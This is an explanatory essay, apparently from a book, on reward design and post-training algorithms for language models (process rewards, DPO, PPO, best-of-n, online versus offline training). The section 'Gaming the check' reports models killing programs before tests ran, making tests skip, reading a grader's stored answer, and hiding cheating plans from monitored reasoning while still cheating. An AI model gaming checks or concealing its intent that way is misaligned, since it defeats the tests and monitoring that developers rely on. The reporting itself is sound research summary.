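Most step rewards come from a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) provided the strongest early support for them. OpenAI trained reward models on identical sets of solutions to mathematics problems and varied only the labels. Models trained on step labels clearly outperformed those trained on outcome labels, whether the sets had one solution per problem or 200. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) explains that step labels are attractive because they show where a solution went wrong and catch solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.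 But OpenAI's experiment tested only how well the models could pick out correct solutions. It did not train a policy against their scores, which is a harder test because the policy can learn to exploit scoring errors.

DeepSeek tried step rewards early in the development of R1 and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, attributes this partly to the difficulty of defining steps in general reasoning and judging whether they are correct. It adds that a learned model that scores steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs a separate pipeline for retraining. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek checked only the final answer and the format.

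How a developer combines the scores matters a great deal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines the reward for a step as the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. Yang and colleagues report that adding up step rewards is a main cause of hacking, and that using the lowest remaining score instead greatly reduces it. The table compares the three methods on invented examples.

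| Solution | Sum of scores | Sum of logarithms | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps, each scoring 0.9 | 2.7 | −0.32 | 0.9 |
| 10 steps, each scoring 0.9 | 9.0 | −1.05 | 0.9 |
| 10 steps, one scoring 0.1 and the rest 0.9 | 8.2 | −3.25 | 0.1 |

If a solution's reward is the sum of its step scores, a long solution with a serious mistake can earn three times as much as a short one without any. Summing the logarithms of the scores instead penalizes every additional step, which favors short solutions. Using only the lowest step score avoids rewarding or penalizing length and gives the mistake its full weight, but a policy can still earn reward for steps that look right and are wrong.

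Recent sources disagree about how safe step rewards are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* rates them as harder to hack than outcome rewards, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the policy "may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable". The warning is more convincing for training, because DeepSeek's experience supports it and each added reward gives the policy something else to exploit. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) still describes step-level models as more effective in mathematics, though harder to build. Papers such as *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) propose ways to tie step rewards to final results.

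Step scores carry less risk when no policy trains on them. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) scores the steps of finished solutions, and the model tries again from the step with the lowest score. The paper compares labelling methods, one of which samples eight continuations from each step and counts how many succeed. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated values in much the same way, so a process reward model trained on such labels is close to a critic.

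### Rescaling the reward

Christiano and colleagues rescaled rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread, which they called a typical preprocessing step, and the 2019 team did the same. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero, without rescaling them. The shift is harmless because comparisons determine only the differences between scores.

Changing the spread of the rewards does affect the best policy when there is a KL penalty, because doubling every reward is equivalent to halving the penalty's weight. Without a KL penalty, rescaling has little effect, because the usual optimizer, Adam, adjusts for the overall size of the updates. Gao and colleagues expected rescaling to make almost no difference to their runs for this reason. Scaling rewards by a single constant for the whole run therefore does little besides making a given penalty setting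 comparable across reward models.

GRPO made this routine riskier by dividing by the spread of rewards separately for each prompt. With a learned reward model, this can amplify noise into a strong signal.

| Scores of four answers | Predicted chance that a person prefers the best to the worst | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2, 1 | 88% | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 2.01, 2, 2, 1.99 | 50.5% | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |

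The reward model gives the answers in the second row almost the same score, yet GRPO trains on them as strongly as on those in the first row. A reward of 0 or 1 cannot produce score differences this small.

The ablations are few and don't all test the same thing. Zheng and colleagues included reward normalization and clipping in PPO-max because they found that limiting the reward steadied training. Dr. GRPO stopped dividing by the spread of rewards without losing accuracy, but it stopped dividing by length at the same time. *Tricks or Traps?* (2025), by researchers at Alibaba and several universities, tested division by the spread separately. Calculating the spread over the whole batch was more robust than calculating it within each group, and skipping the division helped on easy data, where nearly all answers to a question earn the same reward. These results count against dividing by the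 spread for each prompt, which came from GRPO, but not against the older habit.

### Karpathy's complaint

In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published a short essay called *RLHF is just barely RL*. He asked readers to imagine training AlphaGo with human feedback. Labellers would say which of two board positions they liked better. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, a reward model would imitate this "vibe check", and AlphaGo would learn to play moves that lead to positions people like.

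Karpathy gave two reasons why this would fail. A position can look good without winning the game. Worse, optimization would soon lead to bizarre positions that the reward model happens to score highly. He argued that language models have the same problem. After too much training, the assistant may answer many prompts with "The the the" because the reward model gives this a very high score. Developers can add such cases to the training data, but the policy will learn others, so they have to stop after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

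He still considered RLHF useful, because choosing the best of several poems about paperclips is easier than writing one. But he thought nobody had yet convincingly shown real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale, since nobody knew how to give an objective reward for a summary or a joke.

The title is wrong as a description of the algorithm, because PPO works the same way whether the reward comes from a game or a network. A learned judge is not always the problem either. AlphaGo's critic was learned, but it was trained on the results of actual games. Christiano and colleagues' robots, trained with only 700 human comparisons, did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Karpathy's argument is strongest against a frozen reward model that has never learned from real results, which was the usual kind in RLHF.

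Later results supported his prediction about the length of training. Within five months, DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with rewards based on checking its answers, and its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the company later trained R1 on a mixture of tasks, it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. The two runs had different purposes, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but DeepSeek evidently trusted rewards from checked answers for far longer than preference-based ones.

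The success was in mathematics, programming and logic, where answers are easy to check. DeepSeek still needed a reward model for writing and general helpfulness, so Karpathy's question about the joke remained unanswered.

### Gaming the check

In his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy called verifiable rewards "objective (non-gameable)" and said this was why developers could train on them for so long. They are objective in that a program computes them, but tests are still a proxy for correctness, because incorrect code can pass every test. DeepSeek had to create its own tests for many programming problems. It had a language model write programs that generate test cases, then discarded the cases that correct solutions failed. It kept those that exposed errors in known incorrect solutions, so the tests could still miss a new kind of error.

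Models also learned to avoid tests. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a reasoning model that was being trained to program with reinforcement learning. It discovered that it could end the program before all the tests had run and still be counted as successful. It also found a way to make the test software skip tests. Gao and colleagues had warned in 2022 that their formulas might not hold once models were capable enough to actively manipulate a reward.

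Graders were also vulnerable to gaming. In June 2025, the evaluation organization METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had gamed the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one task, o3 was asked to make a program faster, but it wrote code that found the grader's precomputed answer in memory and returned it. The rate was below 1% on a larger collection of tasks. METR noted that o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks, which may explain much of the difference, whereas Go players have no comparable access to the scoring of their game.

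A model can exploit a check without tampering with it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines answers to difficult science questions in which models guess a result and verify it instead of deriving it. If only the final answer counts, guessing is always at least as good as giving up, and a lucky guess scores as well as a derivation. The paper conjectures that training on verifiable rewards encourages this habit, but it reports no training experiment to support the claim. A user who only needs the answer may not mind, but the benchmark score then overstates how well the model can reason.

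The paper suggests penalizing a bad process as well as a wrong outcome, which brings back the difficulties of step rewards. Baker and colleagues had already tried a version of this by penalizing their model whenever its written reasoning showed a plan to cheat. With enough training, the model stopped writing down such plans but kept cheating.

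## Could the reinforcement learning step have been left out?

Once a developer has chosen a reward, a reference model and a weight β for the KL penalty, a short formula gives the best possible policy. Reinforcement learning is one way to approximate that policy. Developers knew of at least two simpler ways by the time PPO became standard, and they gained another in 2023.

### The policy that RLHF is looking for

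For a single prompt, RLHF maximizes the average of r − β log(π / π_ref) over the policy's answers. Since r equals β log e^(r/β), the two terms combine into one:

r − β log(π / π_ref) = β log(π_ref · e^(r/β) / π)

The product π_ref · e^(r/β) does not add up to 1 over all possible answers, so it isn't yet a probability. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), makes it one:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

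With this definition, the average becomes

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a similar proof and notes that the result was already known in control as inference, a branch of control theory that treats choosing actions as a probability problem.

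Suppose the reference model gives a poor answer (reward 0) with probability 0.9 and a good one (reward 1) with probability 0.1.

| β | Weight of the poor answer | Weight of the good answer | Best probability of the good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 · e¹ = 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 · e² = 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.1 · e⁴ = 5.46 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 · e¹⁰ = 2,203 | 0.9996 |

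At β = 0.5, even a perfectly trained model would give the poor answer more than half the time. Anyone can work this out by hand when there are only two answers, but with real text, Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. There are far too many to score, so the early teams used PPO to approximate the result.

### Reward as evidence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior belief, e^(r/β) is the strength of the evidence, and π* is the updated belief. In the example, the good answer starts at odds of 1 to 9. At β = 0.5, the evidence multiplies those odds by e², or 7.4, giving odds of 7.4 to 9, a probability of 0.45. Lowering β makes the reward count as stronger evidence.

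"RL with KL Penalties Is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference" concludes that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward is perfect and the model has explored everything. Always choosing the best move is right for a Go player, but a chatbot should be able to write more than one poem. Generative distributional control gets comparable results by pulling the model towards a target distribution without maximizing any reward. The paper therefore credits the good results to matching a target distribution rather than to maximizing reward.

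This argument is good as applied to the objective but weaker as applied to the algorithm. Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of a target from the method of reaching it, and PPO remains a legitimate way to reach this target. Real training may also stop well short of the target. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from where it started. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their view offers little help with practical settings. Its practical value lies in drawing attention to the formula, which turned out to be useful.

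### How DPO avoids sampling

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the formula for the reward instead of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

A reward model predicts people's choices from the difference between two answers' scores. Both answers have the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both scores and cancels. The term that nobody could calculate is gone, and only probabilities that the two models can report are left. DPO therefore trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with the loss

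−log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

Here y_w is the answer people preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ converts a difference in scores into a probability. This is the loss for training a reward model, with the policy's own log ratio in place of the score.

In the example with β = 0.5, the policy starts out equal to the reference model, so both log ratios are 0 and the predicted chance that people prefer the good answer is 50%. If training raises that answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.2, the prediction rises to 60%. At 0.45 it reaches 73%, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. So if people prefer the good answer 73% of the time, DPO settles on the same policy that the formula gives.

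Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. The change is larger when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

DPO needs no sampling because its loss is computed on existing answers. It needs no separate reward model because the log ratio between the policy and the reference model serves as one. It also needs no critic, because a critic reduces the noise in gradients estimated from sampled rewards, and DPO doesn't estimate gradients that way. DPO therefore keeps only two of PPO's four networks, the policy and the reference model.

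However, DPO's equivalence with RLHF has a gap, because each comparison gives information about only the two answers in it. Suppose the probability of the preferred answer falls from 0.10 to 0.08 and that of the other answer falls from 0.10 to 0.02. The loss improves because the preferred answer is now four times as likely as the other, but 0.10 of the probability has moved to answers that nobody judged. PPO would soon sample those answers, so the reward model could score them low and the KL penalty could limit the shift toward them. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed this problem with DPO in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, using a toy example with eight prompts and eight possible answers. DPO raised the probability of one answer from 0.11 to 0.23 although it was missing from the comparisons.

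### Choosing the best of several answers

In December 2021, shortly before InstructGPT, OpenAI had a direct comparison between reinforcement learning and a much simpler method. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. They first trained the model to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations and trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons between answers. They then tried two ways of using the reward model, reinforcement learning with PPO and the simpler best-of-n sampling.

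People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time, and they preferred the PPO model's answer to the imitation model's 58% of the time. Combining the two methods did little better than best-of-64 alone, and the team left reinforcement learning out of its final models. John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, was one of the project's four leaders.

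Best-of-n is powerful because only one of the n samples has to be good. If each sample has a 10% chance of being good and the scorer always recognizes a good answer, the best of 4 samples is good 34% of the time, the best of 16 is good 81% of the time, and the best of 64 almost always is. Nakano and colleagues suggest other reasons for its success. The web is unpredictable, so a model with 64 attempts can visit more pages and evaluate them with hindsight. PPO also needs tuning, and because the reward model was trained mostly on answers from the imitation model, with or without best-of-n, PPO may have exploited its errors more easily than best-of-n did.

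The disadvantage is that the model must generate 64 answers to every user's question. Nakano and colleagues found that PPO did help when less computation was available at the time of use, as is normal for a popular chatbot. This is a good reason to train the improvement into the weights, but not by itself a reason to use PPO to do so.

### Imitating the best answers

A developer can use supervised learning to train a model toward higher reward. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) samples several answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward, fine-tunes the model on those answers, and repeats. These steps happen one after another, so only one model has to be in memory at a time.

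*RAFT: Reward rAnked FineTuning for Generative Foundation Model Alignment* compared RAFT with PPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, using Llama-7B. The average reward was 0.77 after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, 2.08 after PPO and 2.29 after RAFT with 32 samples per prompt. RAFT took about seven hours and the fastest PPO run nearly nine. But the comparison was uneven because PPO ran out of memory on the researchers' hardware, so they used it to train only a small set of added weights, while RAFT updated the full network. A PPO run with a weaker KL penalty also reached 2.16, though its output was somewhat less fluent. The experiment is better evidence that RAFT is practical on modest hardware than that it beats PPO.

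Meta used the same idea on a large scale. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the chat model's first rounds of RLHF used only this method, which Meta calls rejection sampling fine-tuning. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated the samples, and the smaller models learned from its best answers. After the fourth version, Meta added PPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) still describes sampling 10 to 30 answers per prompt and using a reward model to choose the one to imitate.

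Meta used filtered fine-tuning for most of a major project, though it evidently thought PPO could add something. Filtered fine-tuning has the weakness of discarding bad answers. Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO, which also learns from bad answers, achieves higher reward than RAFT, a filtered fine-tuning method, from the same samples. Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment shows how this can happen, since imitating a successful answer also copies any invalid steps in it.

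Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, sort the methods by two properties.

| Method | Learns from the model's own fresh answers | Directly makes bad answers less likely |
|---|---|---|
| PPO and REINFORCE | Yes | Yes |
| DPO | No | Yes |
| RAFT | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred answers in a fixed dataset | No | No |

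In experiments ranging from toy problems to full-sized language models, both properties helped, and having both helped more than having either alone. They mattered most when the best answers were unlikely under the reference model. When the best answers were already likely, supervised learning on fixed data could do well. This may be why early studies of chatbots disagreed so much about whether reinforcement learning was necessary.

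### PPO against DPO

Rafailov and colleagues, who invented DPO, ran the first comparison, and it favoured DPO. They trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarize Reddit posts with each method, and hardly tuned DPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's beat them 57% of the time. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's beat them 26% of the time.

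In a smaller experiment on writing positive film reviews, DPO got more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. Both methods aim at the same policy, so this result compares how well they optimize. The dialogue experiment gives much less evidence about PPO, because its only PPO model was a public one that never did better than the untrained base model. Rafailov and colleagues therefore used the best of 128 answers as a stand-in for PPO, and DPO matched it.

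Xu and colleagues suspected that such results came from badly tuned PPO. They trained the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on programming problems and gave it five attempts at each. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the model solved 38.6% of the easiest problems. A basic PPO set-up with 64 answers per batch made it much worse, but three changes to the set-up fixed this.

| PPO version | Introductory problems solved |
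|---|---|
| Basic | 18.0% |
| With normalized advantages | 38.1% |
| With a larger batch as well | 42.3% |
| With a slowly updated reference model as well | 44.4% |

Normalizing advantages and using large batches were common practice in deep RL, so in this case developers who followed more of that tradition would have had a better PPO implementation.

With its settings corrected, PPO did better than DPO on dialogue. GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and rated the rest as ties. The gap was larger on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems. Each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten that passed the public tests. The supervised model solved 15.2% of the problems and PPO raised this to 22.4%, while DPO solved none.

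DPO's score of zero is an unfair measure of the method, as the broken public model was of PPO. DPO had learned from correct and incorrect programs that came with the dataset, and it ended up writing meaningless code. An iterative version, which samples new answers from the model between rounds of DPO, still scored only 3.2%. PPO's lead had exceptions. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning on the easier collection of problems. On a safety dataset, iterative DPO gave safe answers slightly more often than PPO, though its answers were much less helpful. Hamish Ivison and colleagues also found PPO ahead in 2024, but by a far smaller margin.

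The safety experiment suggests that DPO lacked training data resembling what the model would write. Ordinary DPO on an unsuitable starting model gave safe answers only 55% of the time. Fine-tuning the starting model on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised this to 72%. When Xu and colleagues then replaced the dataset's answers with the model's own and labeled them with a reward model, the rate reached 87% after one round and 99.7% after two.

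### Fresh answers against fixed ones

PPO and DPO differ in their loss, their networks and their data, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of the data in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used a relative of DPO called IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two log ratios. The offline version trained on a fixed set of answers, while the online version trained on answers the current policy had just generated, labelled by a preference model. Both used the same loss. The preference model had learned from the same comparisons as the offline policy, so the online version had no extra information about what people prefer.

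A larger preference model stood in for the human judges, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. On all four datasets, the online policy reached a higher peak than the offline one and generally did better at any given KL divergence, even though only the offline policy had the benefit of a search over settings.

Tang and colleagues then tested the obvious explanations. One was that the online policy sees a wider variety of answers, so they saved every answer from an online run, with its label, shuffled the collection and gave it to the offline version. This helped little on three of the four datasets, although the examples were identical and only their order had changed. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. Another explanation was that the fixed answers were too poor, so they generated new pairs with a finished online policy, which wrote very good answers. The offline version did badly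 on those too. Larger policies did not close the gap either.

The shuffling result makes sense if comparisons are most useful when they concern mistakes the model currently makes. A late policy learns little from an early answer that it would no longer write. The offline policies became better at telling which answer in the dataset people preferred, but they wrote worse answers than the online policies, so learning to rank existing answers is evidently a different skill from learning to write good ones.

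These models had only 770 million parameters, and the preferences were simulated. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and varied how often the copy that writes the answers receives the latest weights. For mathematics, a program checked the answers. For general instructions, a reward model chose the best and worst answers in each group, and GPT-4 models judged the results on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

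| Method | New weights for the answering copy | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | Every update | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Every update | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO captured about half of the available improvement. Online DPO and GRPO performed similarly, and which did better depended on the benchmark. On mathematics, DPO scored 58.9, as high as any other method, even when the model generating the answers received new weights only every 100 updates. The same interval was too unstable on general instructions, at least with the settings used. The answers therefore don't have to come from the latest weights, which suits asynchronous training.

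Lanchantin and colleagues tested only one starting model. Their reward model also gave higher scores to long answers, so they corrected for length when choosing which checkpoint to test. But the gap between fixed and fresh answers appeared on mathematics too, where a program scored the answers.

### Why fresh answers help

It is odd that the reinforcement learning step helps at all, because a reward model contains no more information than the comparisons it learned from, and a policy cannot create information about human preferences by generating its own text. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that online and offline training lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, mainly that both optimize perfectly and that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of preferences.

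Swamy and colleagues explain the difference in practice the same way Karpathy explained why RLHF is useful: judging is often easier than writing. If good summaries follow a simple rule, a reward model can learn the rule from a limited number of comparisons, and reinforcement learning can then search for a policy that satisfies it. DPO has to learn the policy directly from the comparisons. Swamy and colleagues tested this and several other explanations on Reddit summaries and found the least evidence against this one. Tang and colleagues' measurements also support it, since their separate preference models judged pairs more accurately than policies of the same size did. It probably isn't the full explanation, though, because the same preference model labeled the shuffled answers, and they still didn't help much.

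Two parts of reinforcement learning proved worth keeping. One is the loop in which the model answers, a reward model or a program scores the answers, and the improved model produces the next answers. The other is learning from bad answers as well as good ones. The choice of loss inside the loop matters much less. Online DPO loses most of what made DPO attractive, because it again needs sampling and something to score the samples, and it drops only the critic from PPO's networks.

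PPO was easier to leave out than reinforcement learning itself. In 2022, OpenAI could have built a decent assistant with filtered fine-tuning, and its own WebGPT results gave it some reason to try. But filtered fine-tuning samples answers from the current model and scores them, so it already contains most of the reinforcement learning loop. Only offline DPO, which came later, leaves that loop out.

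Most recipes that developers published in 2025 use DPO alongside online training. When Meta announced Llama 4 that April, it described light supervised fine-tuning, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO to fix remaining problems with response quality. Meta had found that too much supervised fine-tuning and DPO beforehand limited exploration in the online stage and hurt reasoning, programming and mathematics. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 reasoning models with DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It built each preference pair from a strong model's answer and a much weaker model's, so nobody had to compare them by hand. DeepSeek trained R1 without DPO but kept filtered fine-tuning between two stages of reinforcement learning.

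## How much does the choice of algorithm matter?

Meta, the Allen Institute for AI and DeepSeek settled on different combinations of algorithms in 2025. They also used different base models, data and rewards, so comparing their models can't show which algorithm was best. Deep RL benchmarks avoid this problem because every researcher gets the same game and score, and every agent starts from random weights, so little besides the algorithm and its settings can differ. People who work this way for years come to expect progress from better algorithms. That expectation suits language models only if the algorithm still matters a lot when the data, reward and starting model can vary too.

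### Doubts within deep RL

Deep RL researchers had begun to question their own comparisons before anyone trained a chatbot this way. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained the simulated runner HalfCheetah ten times with TRPO, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the averages differed enough to suggest two different algorithms (p = 0.0016). There are 126 ways to make such a split, so the result shows that five runs can mislead badly but doesn't show how often this happens. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), none of the deep RL papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used more than five runs.

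The code used to implement an algorithm also mattered. With the same settings, three public implementations of TRPO reached average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205 on the HalfCheetah task. Rankings also depended on the task. Of four algorithms, DDPG came first on HalfCheetah and last on the other three tasks.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, asked why PPO did better than TRPO. The usual explanation was clipping, but the PPO program in OpenAI's Baselines library also contained nine smaller changes that the TRPO program lacked, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate during training. Engstrom and colleagues took these changes out of PPO, added them to TRPO, and trained at least 80 agents for each combination.

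| Algorithm | Extra details | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

TRPO with the implementation details beat PPO without them on every task, and on Humanoid it also beat the full version of PPO. PPO with the details but without clipping also outscored the version that had only clipping, although its details were chosen by searching for the best combination.

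Ziegler and colleagues had taken their PPO code from the same library a year earlier, so the first RLHF system probably inherited some of these details along with the algorithm. Anyone who had adopted deep RL researchers' criticisms of their own field along with its methods would have had good reason to doubt that the algorithm itself explained the results.

### Changing the data, the reward and the algorithm

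Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, varied four parts of preference training on the same model, the 13-billion-parameter TÜLU 2. They tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, programming, truthfulness, safety and following instructions. Before preference training, the model averaged 56.8.

| Change | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
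| Worst to best of 14 preference datasets, with DPO | 51.5 | 61.0 |
| DPO to PPO, on the best dataset | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| 13-billion to 70-billion-parameter reward model | 62.2 | 62.8 |
| More mathematics and programming prompts | 62.8 | 62.4 |

The first row overstates how much the data matters relative to the algorithm, because the gap between the best and worst of 14 options will usually be larger than the gap between two options. A fairer comparison uses the five datasets on which the team tried both algorithms. Changing the dataset moved the average by up to 6.3 points with either algorithm, while switching from DPO to PPO added between 0.1 and 1.2 points. Part of the dataset effect comes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where volunteers compare chatbots and seem to prefer less safe answers. Without it, the best dataset is still more than 4 points ahead of the worst.

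PPO's average gain was only 0.7 points, but the difference varied by task. PPO was 2.9 points better at programming and 2.5 points worse on truthfulness, so a developer who cares mostly about code has more reason to prefer it than the average gain alone would give.

When Ivison and colleagues used a larger and a smaller reward model to pick the best of 16 answers, the larger one raised scores by 10.3 points and the smaller by 5.8. After PPO training, however, the difference shrank to 0.6 points, and most of that came from the mathematics test GSM8K. A better reward model evidently doesn't guarantee a much better trained model. The choice of prompts had a large effect only when the team targeted a single test. Training on GSM8K's own practice questions with the larger reward model raised the GSM8K score from 46% to 62%.

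These experiments compare alternatives that already work. Lanchantin and colleagues found a much larger difference between DPO on fixed answers and DPO on fresh ones, and a method that makes training collapse does more harm than any dataset in the table. Ivison and colleagues found that once a developer has avoided such failures, better data is likely to help more than a different algorithm.

### The ceiling and the speed

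Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards runs for much longer, so a change can affect how fast the model improves, how good it eventually gets, or both. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours separating the two. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and measured its success on 1,000 problems they had held back, with 16 answers to each. They then fitted a curve to the results:

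R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the success rate after compute C, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In the invented example below, two recipes start at 0.20 and have a B of 1.

| Recipe | Ceiling A | C_mid | After 1,000 GPU-hours | After 16,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
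| Fast | 0.50 | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Slow | 0.60 | 2,000 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

A team that stopped after 1,000 GPU-hours would choose the worse recipe. Khatri and colleagues saw this with batch size, as small batches performed better at first but worse later.

They started from a method much like GRPO with DAPO's clipping limits and changed one part at a time. Replacing the loss with GSPO or with CISPO, a form of REINFORCE that caps the importance weights, clearly raised the ceiling. So did calculating the model's final layer in 32-bit precision, which raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. This second change is not an algorithm and would not appear in a description of GRPO. It made little difference whether they divided advantages by the spread within each prompt, by the spread across the batch, or not at all.

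The researchers then combined the best options into one recipe, ScaleRL, and put back one old part at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. This time, most versions reached about the same ceiling. Putting back DAPO's loss mainly slowed learning, lowering B from 2.01 to 1.77. Even undoing the precision fix hardly mattered for this model, though it still hurt a larger one.

The two sets of experiments are compatible if some of the changes fix the same problem. Higher precision reduces the rounding differences between the generator and the trainer, and a more tolerant loss reduces the harm those differences do, so a recipe with one of these fixes may not need the other much. Khatri and colleagues found that the precision fix helps GRPO and DAPO most, which supports part of this explanation. A paper that adds either fix to a baseline with neither can therefore report a large, real gain that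 disappears in a system that already has one of them.

Ceilings also varied by about 0.02 across three identical runs, much less than the 0.09 gain from the precision fix but enough to hide a modest improvement. Longer answers, larger batches and a larger model all raised the ceiling. Meta's Llama 4 Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. That advantage depended on compute Meta had already used in pretraining, which comparisons of algorithms usually leave out.

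Few researchers can check such results. A run of 16,000 GPU-hours would take about 12 weeks on a machine with eight GPUs and would test only one change a single time.

### Rankings that depend on the model

A smaller study may still give the right answer for the model it uses, but that answer may not hold for other models. *Tricks or Traps?* tested common techniques on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using both the plain pretrained version of each and the version Alibaba had already post-trained. It used training sets at three levels of difficulty and measured accuracy on six mathematics tests.

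The best choice often depended on the starting model. Raising the upper clipping limit helped the post-trained models but did little for the pretrained ones and sometimes made them worse. Giving every token equal weight worked better for pretrained models, while giving every answer equal weight usually worked better for post-trained ones. The best clipping limit also differed between the two model sizes. The post-trained models gained only about 2 points from further training, so a better algorithm could not add much.

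The team also built a method without a critic that added only two of the techniques to plain PPO clipping: weighting tokens equally and dividing advantages by the spread of the whole batch. This method outperformed both GRPO and the more elaborate DAPO. But Khatri and colleagues, using a different model and far more compute, found that dividing by the batch's spread made almost no difference.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 variants of DPO under identical conditions and found that the ranking of algorithms changed between models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. An earlier benchmark tested 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs but at only one model size, so it could not have detected this change.

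The paper also corrects for the number of comparisons, which matters when a field produces dozens of variants. Suppose 20 variants are exactly as good as the original, and each has a 5% chance of looking significantly better by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks better is 64%. The paper uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so the threshold for each of the 20 variants would be 0.25%. Separate research groups that each publish one variant never make this correction, and the unsuccessful variants mostly go unpublished.

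*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on post-training, recommends starting with plain GRPO and adding a variant only to fix a failure that has occurred. For example, the book says RLOO should be "slightly cleaner, not different in kind", as the algebra of the two baselines implies.

### Gains that fit inside the noise

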